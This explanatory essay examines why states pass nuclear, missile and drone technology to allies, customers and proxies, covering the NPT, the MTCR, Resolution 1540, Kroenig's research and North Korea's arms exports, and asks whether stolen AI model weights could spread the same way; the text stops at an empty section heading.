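# Why states pass sensitive military technology to allies and proxies, and whether they would share stolen AI models

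## What onward transfer is and what rules govern it

Onward transfer occurs when a state passes a sensitive technology to another state, or to an armed or hacking group. The state may have built the technology, bought it or stolen it. States have passed on complete missiles, nuclear designs, attack drones and tools for breaking into computers, but no state is publicly known to have given another a nuclear weapon to keep. The central question is when a state that holds a dangerous technology chooses to pass it on, to whom, and in what form.

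Stolen technology can spread as widely as any other technology. Pakistan enriched uranium using centrifuge designs that the engineer A.Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and a network around Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

The supplier is the party that passes a technology on, and the recipient is the party that gets it. A recipient that sends the technology, or its own copy, to a third party re-exports it and becomes a supplier too. An ally is a state that has a defence treaty or a standing military partnership with the supplier, as Britain has with the United States. Many recipients are only customers, states that pay the supplier and owe it nothing further.

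A proxy is a group outside a state's own forces that receives support from the state and acts partly on its behalf. For example, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, takes money and missiles from Iran, but it also runs a political party with its own voters and has its own disputes. A proxy has less territory and less of a government for an enemy to threaten than an ally does, and its sponsor can more easily deny having armed it.

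### What can move

Transfers differ in how much the recipient can still do after the supplier stops helping. A finished weapon usually has the least lasting effect. China delivered complete DF-3 ballistic missiles to Saudi Arabia in the late 1980s, which immediately gave the Saudis a strike range they could not have developed themselves. But missiles age, each launch depletes the stock, and the buyer needs the seller for parts.

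A recipient learns more from assembling a weapon from a kit than from receiving it finished. In the 1990s Russia began shipping Su-27 fighter aircraft to China in pieces, for a factory in Shenyang to assemble. Workers who assemble an aircraft learn how its parts fit together and which are hard to make, even while the engines still come from abroad.

A supplier gives up more control when it transfers drawings, because the recipient can copy them and the supplier cannot take them back. Western officials believe that China gave Pakistan the design of a tested nuclear warhead in the early 1980s. Inspectors found Chinese-language warhead documents in Libya two decades later, after Khan's network had sold them on. Drawings do not convey tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down, such as how to machine a difficult metal or recognize a failing weld.

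A recipient with a production line no longer has to wait for shipments. Iran first sold Russia finished Shahed attack drones, then helped it make them at a plant in Tatarstan, where Russian engineers could freely alter the design.

Trained people come last in the order because they can teach others and work on problems the supplier never foresaw. In the 1950s the Soviet Union trained Chinese nuclear specialists and sent advisers to China. It withdrew the advisers in 1960, but China still tested its first bomb in 1964.

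The ranking is rough because skilled people without uranium cannot build a bomb, and a single finished warhead would change a recipient's position faster than any set of drawings. Most deals also mix the forms, so a missile sale comes with manuals and training.

### The rules

The oldest of the main rules is the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Governments began signing it in July 1968, and its members agreed in 1995 to keep it in force indefinitely. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

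Under Article I, the five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes allies. They also promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. This second promise is narrower, because it leaves the five free to help one another with design work. Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them.

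Article II does not expressly stop a non-nuclear-weapon state from helping someone else build a bomb. Article III closes part of that gap. Members may not supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process it, for peaceful purposes unless the material is under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards (inspections and accounting). The clause does not mention drawings or advice.

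The treaty binds only its members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, relying on Article X, which lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. China joined only in 1992, roughly a decade after it reportedly gave Pakistan the warhead design. So some of the most consequential suppliers were outside the treaty when they supplied the technology.

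Missiles have no equivalent treaty, but exporters have had an understanding, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), since April 1987. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, describes it as voluntary and lists 35 members, including most of the world's main missile manufacturers. Its central threshold covers rockets and drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The 500-kilogram figure was the founders' estimate of the weight of a simple early nuclear warhead.

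The regime's own summary, *Missile Technology Control Regime*, describes two categories of goods. Category I covers complete systems above the threshold, the factories that make them, and major parts such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Category II covers smaller-payload systems that can still fly 300 kilometres, and a long list of materials and equipment that mostly have other uses. Members apply the "greatest restraint" to Category I and have more latitude with Category II. Within Category I, the rules are strictest for factories, which members may not transfer at all. Members should presume against selling a complete system but may do so in rare cases.

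Space rockets are hard to regulate because, according to the MTCR summary, the technology in a satellite launcher is virtually identical to that in a ballistic missile. The guidelines are explicitly not meant to hinder national space programmes, so a state can present help for a friend's missile programme as help for a space programme.

None of this has the force of a treaty. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, described the regime as a set of "political commitments". This leaves members room to interpret the rules themselves. The paper describes how Washington, after trying to get the other members to loosen the controls on a subcategory of drones, announced its own more permissive reading. Russia is a member, but China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan are not. China has stated that it complies, according to Goods Across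 Borders' *Missile Technology Control Regime*, a guide for exporters.

Both instruments deal mainly with transfers between states. The main rule on transfers to armed groups is UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted on 28 April 2004, within months of the exposure of Khan's network. It bars all states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to get, make, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. States must also outlaw such activity at home and keep control of the relevant materials, including at their borders.

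Unlike the NPT, this resolution binds every UN member, and none can opt out or withdraw. According to a briefing paper from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, the Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace. It could then act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it make binding rules.

Resolution 1540 limits "means of delivery" to missiles and other unmanned systems specially designed to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A state that gives a proxy rockets with ordinary explosive warheads therefore does not breach the resolution, though it may breach one of the Security Council's separate arms embargoes on particular countries and groups.

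The last rule is a private agreement between supplier and recipient. Exporters of major weapons commonly make the buyer promise not to pass them on without permission. American law requires this promise from states that receive American arms, and other exporters write it into the terms of sale. When Poland wanted to send German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine in January 2023, it needed Germany's permission, although the tanks had long belonged to the Polish army. Under the MTCR guidelines, suppliers of the most sensitive missile goods should obtain the same promise for replicas and derivatives.

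A right of consent legally binds the buyer, but in practice its force depends on what the supplier can withhold, usually spare parts, ammunition and future sales. The right also exists only because the buyer agreed to it. A state that stole a technology made no such agreement with the party it stole from, so any restraint it shows must have another cause.

### Model weights

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where a state might steal a model's weights and pass them on. Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would respond to AI-related threats, describes weights as the combined result of everything costly that went into the model: computing power, data and refinements of method. It adds that in some cases a thief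 could use the full model at "a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), notes that the weights sit in what amounts to a single computer file, and equates access to that file with having trained the model oneself. This slightly overstates what a thief gains, because the thief gets neither the developer's staff nor its computers. Still, the file is comparable to warhead designs and missile factories, since it is expensive to create and a hostile state has reason to want it. It can be copied like a design drawing, but unlike a drawing, it can do the work itself when run.

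None of the four rules above was written for such a file. The NPT and Resolution 1540 concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the MTCR covers software only where it serves missiles. The conditions a developer sets on its model bind only the customers who accepted them. Developers do regard theft as grave. Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, proposed a policy framework in June that would class the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". But such a definition governs the company that loses the weights and does not restrain a foreign state that has them.

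So far the problem is hypothetical. Bengio, Clare and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to their *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

A year later that statement needs a qualification. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company confirmed in November that the first breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. 林 (2026) writes in a Taiwanese report, *警惕AI資安風險*, that the intruders gained access to incomplete model weights.

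This falls well short of a state stealing a frontier model. The weights were partial and belonged to customers of a hosting firm. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first breach to a known criminal group seeking money. But the episode does show how slowly such facts come out. 林 notes that in its first notice, Fireworks said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. That account changed about a month later. A state that stole weights would have strong reason to hide the theft from the victim, so the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has happened.

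American officials have accused Chinese firms of a different practice, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that AI companies based in China were distilling leading American models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Distillation reproduces some of the original model's abilities, but the original's weights never leave the developer's computers, so the warning is not a report of stolen weights.

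The most recent reporting still describes the theft of a frontier model as a danger, not as something that has happened. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the finding that both companies were at or just below the third level of a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute that has long worked on national security. A developer at the third level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

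Anthropic disputed the assessment, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But in its own August risk report, according to Faisal, Anthropic put state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no other frontier developer could yet stop them either.

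## Strategic reasons for giving nuclear help

A state that helps another build a nuclear weapon creates a danger that it may one day face itself. In *Exporting the Bomb*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2009) argues that some states help anyway for strategic reasons, when a new nuclear state will trouble their rivals more than themselves. He also tested the usual explanation, that poor countries with nuclear programmes sell what they have for money, and found that the data did not support it.

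*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) deals with sensitive nuclear assistance. Kroenig defines this as helping another state design or build a nuclear weapon, giving it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helping it build a plant that could make that material, either by enriching uranium or by reprocessing spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The definition excludes missiles, bombers, research reactors, power stations and scientific exchanges.

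### Who bears the cost

The theory starts from the fact that a new nuclear arsenal harms some states more than others. In *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk on the later book of the same name, Kroenig (2010) calls a state powerful relative to another if it could invade that state with ground troops. The United States and some of Iran's neighbours are powerful relative to Iran. Most other countries could not conceivably invade Iran, so they count as weak relative to it, even if they are rich.

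A powerful state loses much when a country within its reach acquires nuclear weapons. It can no longer safely invade, and its threats to do so become less believable. A crisis between the new nuclear state and a neighbour may draw the powerful state in. It must spend diplomatic effort and intelligence on watching the new arsenal. Its alliances may loosen, because an ally with its own bomb needs less protection. A weak state suffers almost none of these losses, since it was never going to invade and has no protection to offer. It may even gain if the new arsenal constrains a stronger rival.

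Kroenig argues that powerful states get much of their influence from protecting others and do not want to lose it, according to George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb* in the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Kroenig is answering the objection that powerful states should welcome the spread of nuclear weapons, because allies with their own bombs would no longer need expensive protection.

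Kroenig derives three predictions from this reasoning:

- A state is less likely to give nuclear help the more powerful it is relative to the recipient, because it would be limiting its own freedom to use force.
- A state is more likely to help a country with which it shares an enemy, because the enemy will bear the cost.
- A state that relies on a superpower for its security is less likely to help anyone. Superpowers can send forces almost anywhere, so they oppose new nuclear states everywhere and press their dependants not to create them.

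In this theory, a shared enemy is the only condition that gives a state a reason to help. The supplier's weakness and independence just reduce the drawbacks of helping, so the theory needs another motive to explain why a supplier would help a recipient with which it shares no enemy.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker made a different case for spreading nuclear weapons in an earlier paper, *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (1982). They reasoned that nuclear weapons are most dangerous when only one side in a conflict has them, because that side can use them without fear of retaliation. Giving nuclear weapons to a state whose enemy already has them could therefore make nuclear war less likely. The argument assumes that the new owner can keep its weapons safe from accidents and surprise attack, which is hardest in the first years after it gets them.

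Bueno de Mesquita and Riker asked whether selective proliferation would make the world safer. Kroenig (2009) points out in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* that both sides of that debate add up the effects on everyone and overlook who gains and who loses. Even if selective proliferation prevented wars, the United States would have reason to oppose it, because each new arsenal would keep the United States from using force in that region.

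### The test

Kroenig tested the predictions on data for 1951 to 2000. IGERT's *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance*, a summary from the American graduate training programme that supported the work, identifies the potential suppliers as states with nuclear weapons and states that had mastered parts of the process for making nuclear fuel. The potential recipients were all states without nuclear weapons.

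Kroenig counted a transfer only if at least two sources confirmed it. The list in *Importing the Bomb* contains six suppliers and twelve recipients, which form fourteen pairs:

| Supplier | Recipients, with the year help began |
|---|---|
| France | Israel (1959), Japan (1971), Pakistan (1974), Taiwan (1975), Egypt (1980) |
| China | Pakistan (1981), Iran (1984), Algeria (1986) |
| Pakistan | Iran (1987), Libya (1997), North Korea (1997) |
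| Soviet Union | China (1958) |
| Italy | Iraq (1976) |
| West Germany | Brazil (1979) |

The statistical method was logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. If *p* is the chance that a given supplier helps a given recipient in a given year, the model has roughly this form:

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁(relative power) + *b*₂(shared enemy) + *b*₃(dependence on a superpower) + other factors

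The theory predicts that *b*₁ and *b*₃ are negative and *b*₂ is positive. This is hard to test because transfers are so rare. A supplier with a hundred possible recipients over thirty years adds 3,000 observations to the data, of which perhaps one or two are transfers. Ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the chance of such rare events, so Kroenig used a correction that Gary King and Langche Zeng published in 2001.

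All three coefficients were as predicted, according to *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008), the political science site Good Authority's account of the article. These effects are changes in odds, so even a large one leaves a transfer unlikely in any given case. For illustration, if a pair of states had a one in 2,000 chance of a transfer each year, a shared enemy that multiplied the chance by four would raise it only to one in 500.

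Economic motives appeared to matter little. According to IGERT's more careful summary, states do sometimes give nuclear help for economic gain, but not when it would undermine their own security.

Good Authority reports that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply nuclear help. This may be because states that wanted to keep the option of supplying stayed out, rather than because the treaty restrained its members. France and China joined only in 1992, and of the suppliers on the list, only Italy and West Germany were members when they began to help.

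### France and Israel

In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. Over the next seven years, as Kroenig recounts in *Importing the Bomb*, France built Israel a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona. France also gave Israel a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble its first weapon.

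The prediction about a shared enemy fits this case very well. France was fighting to keep Algeria, and Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser was helping the Algerian rebels and leading the Arab coalition against Israel. In a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) generally distrusts statistical models of political choices, but concludes that the French archives support Kroenig's reasoning here.

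The French case fits less well on relative power. France was much stronger than Israel and could send troops to the region, as it did in November 1956, when French and British forces landed in Egypt under a plan made with Israel. But American pressure soon forced them to leave. France had learned that it could not use force there against American wishes, so a nuclear-armed Israel did little to reduce France's freedom of action.

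France was also only partly independent of the United States. Michael explains that a nuclear-armed France could disregard American objections, but France did not test its first bomb until February 1960, after it had begun helping Israel. It was also a member of NATO, the American-led alliance, throughout. Secrecy probably helped France avoid American pressure, because the United States could not object to a transfer it had not yet discovered. Kroenig notes that by the time American intelligence agencies recognised the extent of the Israeli programme, Washington had few options left.

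### China and Pakistan

China's help was more direct. According to Kroenig, China gave Pakistan enrichment technology and a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium between 1981 and 1986, along with the warhead design. Michael puts the amount of uranium at 50 kilograms. Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant was fully working. Kroenig says Pakistan assembled its first weapon in 1990. It did not test one until 1998.

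Again there was an obvious shared enemy, India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962 and two wars with Pakistan since then. India had also exploded a nuclear device in 1974. An Indian government worried about a Pakistani bomb would have less attention and fewer forces to spare for China. China and Pakistan also both regarded the Soviet Union as an adversary, particularly after it invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

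China did not depend on a superpower either. It had its own nuclear arsenal, had broken with Moscow two decades earlier and had no American guarantee. The United States had reasons not to press hard, since it was arming the Afghan resistance through Pakistan and wanted China on its side against the Soviet Union.

Relative power is harder to reconcile with the theory. China had about ten times Pakistan's population, a far larger army and a common border with it, so on a simple comparison of strength, China should have been reluctant to help. Kroenig's other measure, the ability to invade, fits the theory better, because the border runs through some of the highest mountains in the world. How well the theory explains a case can therefore depend heavily on which measure of power one chooses.

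According to Michael, A.Q. Khan gave the Chinese knowledge of advanced centrifuges in return, which he had stolen in Europe. This does not refute the strategic explanation, but it makes China's transfer of a bomb design partly an exchange. A study that measures economic motives by national income or trade figures would miss this kind of exchange.

### When superpower pressure works

In 1985 Argentina considered providing Libya with reprocessing facilities but dropped the plan after the US government objected, Michael writes. Kroenig cites Argentina as an example of a supplier that yielded to US pressure, and attributes the decision to its membership in an American-led defence treaty. However, Argentina was deep in debt to foreign banks at the time, and US influence over lenders may have mattered as much as the US promise of protection.

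American allies did not always give way, so a security guarantee does not rule out nuclear exports. In half of the fourteen pairs on Kroenig's list, the supplier is a NATO member: France in five, Italy in one and West Germany in one. The regression can still show that dependence reduces supply, because its data also include the many dependent states that could have helped someone and never did.

Sometimes the superpower chooses not to use its influence. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how American policymakers in the 1960s and 1970s put important partnerships ahead of strict non-proliferation. They tacitly accepted Israel's undeclared arsenal, and eventually agreed to share sensitive technologies with West Germany rather than alienate a front-line ally. A protector can also depend heavily on its ally, which leaves it less free to punish that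 ally.

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) offers a theory of when such pressure succeeds. In this theory, suppliers compete for market share, and buyers play them off against one another to get better technology on looser terms. The great powers try to stop the most dangerous sales, and they do best when there is only one great power, worse when there are two and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry also weakens their efforts because they cannot agree on common limits.

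Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals. Only two did so between 1975 and 1990, and from 1991 to 2014 one state acquired them and one gave them up. Gheorghe's theory predicts this decline, but the earliest group includes the superpowers themselves, and the states that most wanted a bomb may have built theirs first. Gheorghe expects the return to a world of several great powers to make dangerous sales harder to prevent. In Kroenig's account, superpower pressure on a supplier depends mainly on whether the supplier relies on a protector, whereas Gheorghe's theory implies that the same supplier may be free to sell in one decade and not in the next.

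### Few cases and disputed coding

Fourteen pairs are not much evidence for a general theory, and they are not fourteen independent decisions, since France accounts for five and China and Pakistan for three each. A pattern specific to French policy could be mistaken for one that holds for suppliers in general. The correction for rare events removes a statistical bias but does not make up for the small number of cases.

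Kroenig replies that the theory is probabilistic, so a few exceptions do not refute it. This clearly means that help should be more common across many pairs of states when the conditions hold, although Wellerstein finds it hard to see what it means in practice. But if no single exception can refute the theory, then any single success, including the French one, gives it only modest support.

The results also depend on what counts as help. Wellerstein notes that Kroenig leaves out American help to Britain, although Washington essentially accepted that British participation in its wartime bomb project would lead to a British bomb. Including that case would put a superpower among the suppliers. Kroenig's definition also excludes the Canadian-supplied research reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. A broader definition would include such transfers, but also many reactors that never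 contributed to a weapon.

Kroenig holds that the Pakistani government at least implicitly endorsed the country's own nuclear exports, and that Pakistan had come to see the United States as a rival. As Michael summarises the argument, Pakistani leaders felt abandoned after the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and American sanctions after the 1998 nuclear tests left them with little to lose. On this account, Pakistan could make trouble for Washington, with little harm to itself, by giving nuclear help to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

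The timing only partly fits this account. Kroenig dates the start of the exports to 1987, when the Soviet war was still under way and Pakistan was receiving large amounts of American aid, so resentment over the later loss of that aid cannot explain the first deals with Iran. Wellerstein raises the more basic objection that, in a state as divided as Pakistan, it is unclear whose strategy the theory should describe. An individual official or scientist may find a sum very tempting even if it hardly matters to the government.

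This also affects the finding about economic motives. National income may show how badly a country needs money, but not who profits from a particular deal. Michael thinks Kroenig says too little about money as a motive, and cites North Korea's help to Syria as a case that seems to have been driven mainly by it.

The French contracts of the 1970s raise the same doubt, and no rogue scientist was involved. It is hard to name an enemy that France shared with Pakistan or Taiwan, and by 1980 it was helping Egypt, against which it had once armed Israel. *Inter-Continental Rebellion* (2026), a study of French, Canadian and West German nuclear exports to Asia between 1968 and 1978, describes how American efforts to block sales conflicted with the suppliers' interest in commerce and prestige. France largely kept to its own policy, although it stopped work on Pakistan's reprocessing plant in 1978 after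 American pressure. Canada became much more restrictive after India's test. Kroenig's theory helps to explain why France could tolerate these sales, since it had no prospect of invading any of the buyers, but commerce and prestige are a more convincing explanation of why it wanted them.

### Civil nuclear agreements

Civil nuclear trade provides far more cases. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements, signed from 1950 to 2000, to study why states help others with peaceful nuclear technology. It found that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. It found very little support for the rival view that suppliers choose partners according to non-proliferation norms.

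In both studies, therefore, suppliers prefer to help their enemies' enemies, and Fuhrmann's finding rests on more than a handful of transfers. The motives differ somewhat. In Kroenig's theory, the supplier wants the recipient's new capability to constrain a rival, while a supplier may sign a civil agreement mainly to build a friendship with a country that has the same opponent.

Relative power does not play a comparable role in Fuhrmann's account. Strong states sign civil nuclear agreements readily, and the United States and the Soviet Union both used them to court partners. A power reactor under inspection does not stop a stronger state from threatening or invading its owner, so a powerful supplier gives up much less by supplying one than by sharing a bomb design. Researchers disagree about whether civil help spreads weapons. Fuhrmann cites evidence that countries which receive nuclear aid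 are more likely to seek and acquire them, whereas Kroenig, according to Michael, found no evidence that civil cooperation contributes to proliferation.

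## North Korea's missile exports for cash and barter

North Korea is the obvious challenge to Kroenig's finding that money explains little, because its government has openly said it sells missiles for money. In June 1998 the state news agency said the exports were "aimed at obtaining foreign money we need at present" and blamed the United States for isolating the country economically and leaving it no alternative, according to Pollack's *Ballistic Trajectory*, a 2011 study of the trade. Missiles fall outside Kroenig's definition of sensitive nuclear assistance, but North Korea has also exported nuclear technology, sometimes to the same governments.

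### Sellers and customers

The North Korean state runs these sales, and its main exporter is the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID). *Profiting From Proliferation?* (Salisbury and Dolzikova, 2023), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, describes a KOMID official in Syria who imported ball bearings and fibre-optic cable and brought in three North Korean technicians. KOMID also shipped valves and test instruments to Iran. In August 2002 the United States sanctioned the company, under its older name Changgwang Sinyong, for selling missiles to Yemen.

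KOMID's main product was the Scud, a Soviet short-range missile that North Korea had copied from examples Egypt supplied. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korean Missile Exports* lists ranges of 300 kilometres for the Scud-B, 500 for the Scud-C and 1,000 for the Nodong, a scaled-up Scud that could reach Israel from Iran.

Iran was North Korea's first big missile customer. During their war in the 1980s, Iran and Iraq fired missiles at each other's cities, and Iran had trouble keeping its American-made aircraft flying. It obtained some Soviet Scuds through Libya and Syria, then turned to North Korea for more. Syria, Libya, Egypt, Yemen and the United Arab Emirates also bought missiles or parts, and Pakistan acquired Nodongs in the 1990s. Some of these buyers were American partners and several distrusted one another, so North Korea was not choosing its missile customers by whether they shared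 its enemies.

### Numbers and prices

Pollack reconstructed the deliveries from US government data that the Congressional Research Service publishes each year. Developing countries received roughly 1,200 ballistic missiles between 1987 and 2009, more than 40 per cent of them from North Korea. StrategyPage's *Cheap Ballistic Missiles, Shipping Extra* (2011) puts North Korea's exports at 420 missiles from 1987 to 1993, about 30 in the rest of the 1990s and about 60 in the following decade. These figures are rough because the congressional reports round most entries to the nearest ten and do not name North Korea, so Pollack had to infer that it was the only exporter in the "All Others" category.

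StrategyPage puts the price of a Scud at about $1 million. The evidence for such prices is thin. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on weapons policy, based its figure on what an American collector had reportedly paid for a Scud and its launcher. At $1 million each, North Korea would have earned about $60 million a year from 420 missiles, and less than $6 million a year from the roughly 90 it exported over the next sixteen years.

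If the trade earned much more than this, the extra money came from factories, Nodong missiles, spare parts and technicians' fees, which have hardly any public prices. Some customers also paid in kind. StrategyPage reports that Iran and Pakistan probably covered part of the cost with missile and nuclear technology, including centrifuges from Pakistan.

The American scholar Bruce Bechtol gives a far higher figure in *North Korea's Rogue Strategic Pipeline Arming Iran's War Effort* (2026), where he says Iran alone pays North Korea $3 billion a year. That is fifty times what Scud sales would have earned annually at the height of the trade, so almost all of the money would have to be for other arms and services.

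### Why the sales fell

Deliveries of complete missiles collapsed after 1993, too early for foreign navies or sanctions to explain the fall. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led agreement to stop suspicious cargoes, began in 2003, and the UN arms embargo on North Korea dates from 2006.

Pollack concludes that demand for North Korea's missiles had disappeared. Iran and Pakistan had learned to build their own. Syria and Egypt were moving towards doing the same and now bought mainly parts and materials. The Emirates and Yemen wanted only a small missile force, for deterrence or prestige, and then needed only replacements. The 1991 Gulf War had also made ballistic missiles look less useful. Iraq's Scuds did not prevent its defeat, while Western aircraft, cruise missiles and missile defences impressed governments across the region.

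American pressure on the buyers also played a part. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, a North Korean ship carrying fifteen Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the delivery go ahead, but Yemen promised it would be the last.

North Korea helped shrink its own market by selling missile factories. Arms Control Wonk cites a 1992 press report that North Korea had shipped a complete Scud factory to Syria. The Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones* records a 1994 Japanese television report that it had also agreed to build a Nodong plant in Iran. A customer with a factory stops buying complete missiles, though it may need parts for years. Seizures of North Korean missile parts and materials peaked between 1996 and 2000, when sales of complete missiles were at their lowest.

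Bechtol disputes that the trade declined. He told Middle East Eye that exports to the region after 1991 were "far more significant" than during the Cold War, and pointed to factories and longer-range missiles in Iran. The disagreement is largely about what to count, because Pollack's data cover complete missiles but not factories.

UN sanctions restricted what was left of the trade. Salisbury and Dolzikova describe a shift from whole missiles towards technicians, components and joint development, which are harder to intercept. North Korea supplied Iran with an intermediate-range missile, the Musudan, that had serious technical faults. Even so, Iranian technicians later travelled to Pyongyang to work on a large rocket booster, according to a 2016 American sanctions notice.

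### The attempted buyout

If North Korea exported missiles only for money, another government could in principle pay it to stop. The United States opened talks on the exports in 1996. In the 1998 statement in which it admitted the financial motive, North Korea asked the United States to lift its embargo and compensate it for lost sales. In July 2000 North Korean negotiators asked for $1 billion a year, but the United States refused to pay cash.

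In August 2000 Kim Jong Il, then North Korea's leader, told visiting South Korean media executives that his country was selling rockets to Syria and Iran. When Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited Pyongyang that October, he indicated that he would accept compensation other than cash for ending missile exports, including foreign launches of North Korean satellites. The two sides never settled how to verify a deal or what to do about missiles North Korea already had. President Bill Clinton left office in January 2001 without an agreement, and George W. Bush did not take up the offer.

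The $1 billion demand was far more than North Korea could have been earning from complete missiles by then, even allowing for unrecorded sales. It may have been an opening bid. But Kim's readiness to drop the demand for cash suggests that he also saw the exports as something he could trade for better relations with Washington. The deal was never made, so nobody knows whether he would have kept it.

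### The Syrian reactor

Salisbury and Dolzikova know of only four public cases in which North Korea transferred, or tried to sell, technology directly relevant to nuclear weapons:

- In the mid-1990s its technicians helped Pakistan to make krytrons, fast switches used to trigger a nuclear device.
- Inspectors in Libya found 1.7 tonnes of uranium gas, the first part of a planned 20 tonnes. American tests traced the cylinders to North Korea's nuclear centre at Yongbyon, and A.Q. Khan had brokered the sale.
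- An online advertisement exposed in 2016 offered lithium-6, an isotope used in thermonuclear weapons, and gave a telephone number linked to the North Korean embassy in Beijing.
- North Korea helped Syria to build a reactor at Al-Kibar.

The reactor was the largest of these projects. Work began in the late 1990s, and the design was based on North Korea's own plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. Intelligence reports suggested that it could have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007, before it began operating.

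What Syria paid is not publicly known. Michael saw money as the main motive, whereas Pollack has argued that North Korea's few nuclear deals were mostly exchanges of technology, according to Salisbury and Dolzikova. Pollack's account fits the dealings with Pakistan well but those with Syria less well, because Syria had no nuclear technology that North Korea lacked. Syria could have paid with money or through the two countries' joint work on missiles, and money seems more likely.

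### Arms for Russia

Russia began buying North Korean weapons on a large scale in 2023, and the trade soon far exceeded North Korea's earlier arms sales. The fullest account comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up after Russia ended the UN's expert panel. All eleven oppose Russia's war in Ukraine, and much of their evidence comes from unpublished intelligence.

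MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) reports that North Korea sent Russia as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 2024, as well as at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 200 heavy artillery vehicles. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used public sources to reach a lower estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. North Korea also sent more than 11,000 soldiers in late 2024 and at least 3,000 more in early 2025.

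The uncertainty is about how much North Korea has sent Russia. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and found Korean lettering and a part marked "113", which probably stands for 2024 in the North Korean calendar. In April 2025 Russia and North Korea publicly acknowledged that North Korean troops had fought for Russia.

Estimates of what North Korea's support for Russia is worth vary widely. A South Korean institute linked to the country's intelligence service valued the arms and troops at about $11 billion by the end of 2025 and projected $16 billion by the end of 2026 (Park 2026, *NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says*). Other South Korean estimates put the equipment at between $7 billion and $13.8 billion over three years (Kyiv Post, *North Korea Made Billions Arming Russia for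 the Ukraine War, Report Says*). Bloomberg's estimate is up to $22 billion (ZN.ua, *Bloomberg*), which Економічна правда's *Небачені раніше суми* describes as foreign-currency income from 2022 to 2025.

Much of the spread must come from the assumed price of a shell. For 5 million rounds, each extra $200 per round adds $1 billion to the total. Bechtol's figure of $20 billion a year is much harder to accept. The UN estimated North Korea's entire economy at $17.2 billion in 2024, and South Korea's central bank put it at about $25.3 billion.

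### What Russia has given in return

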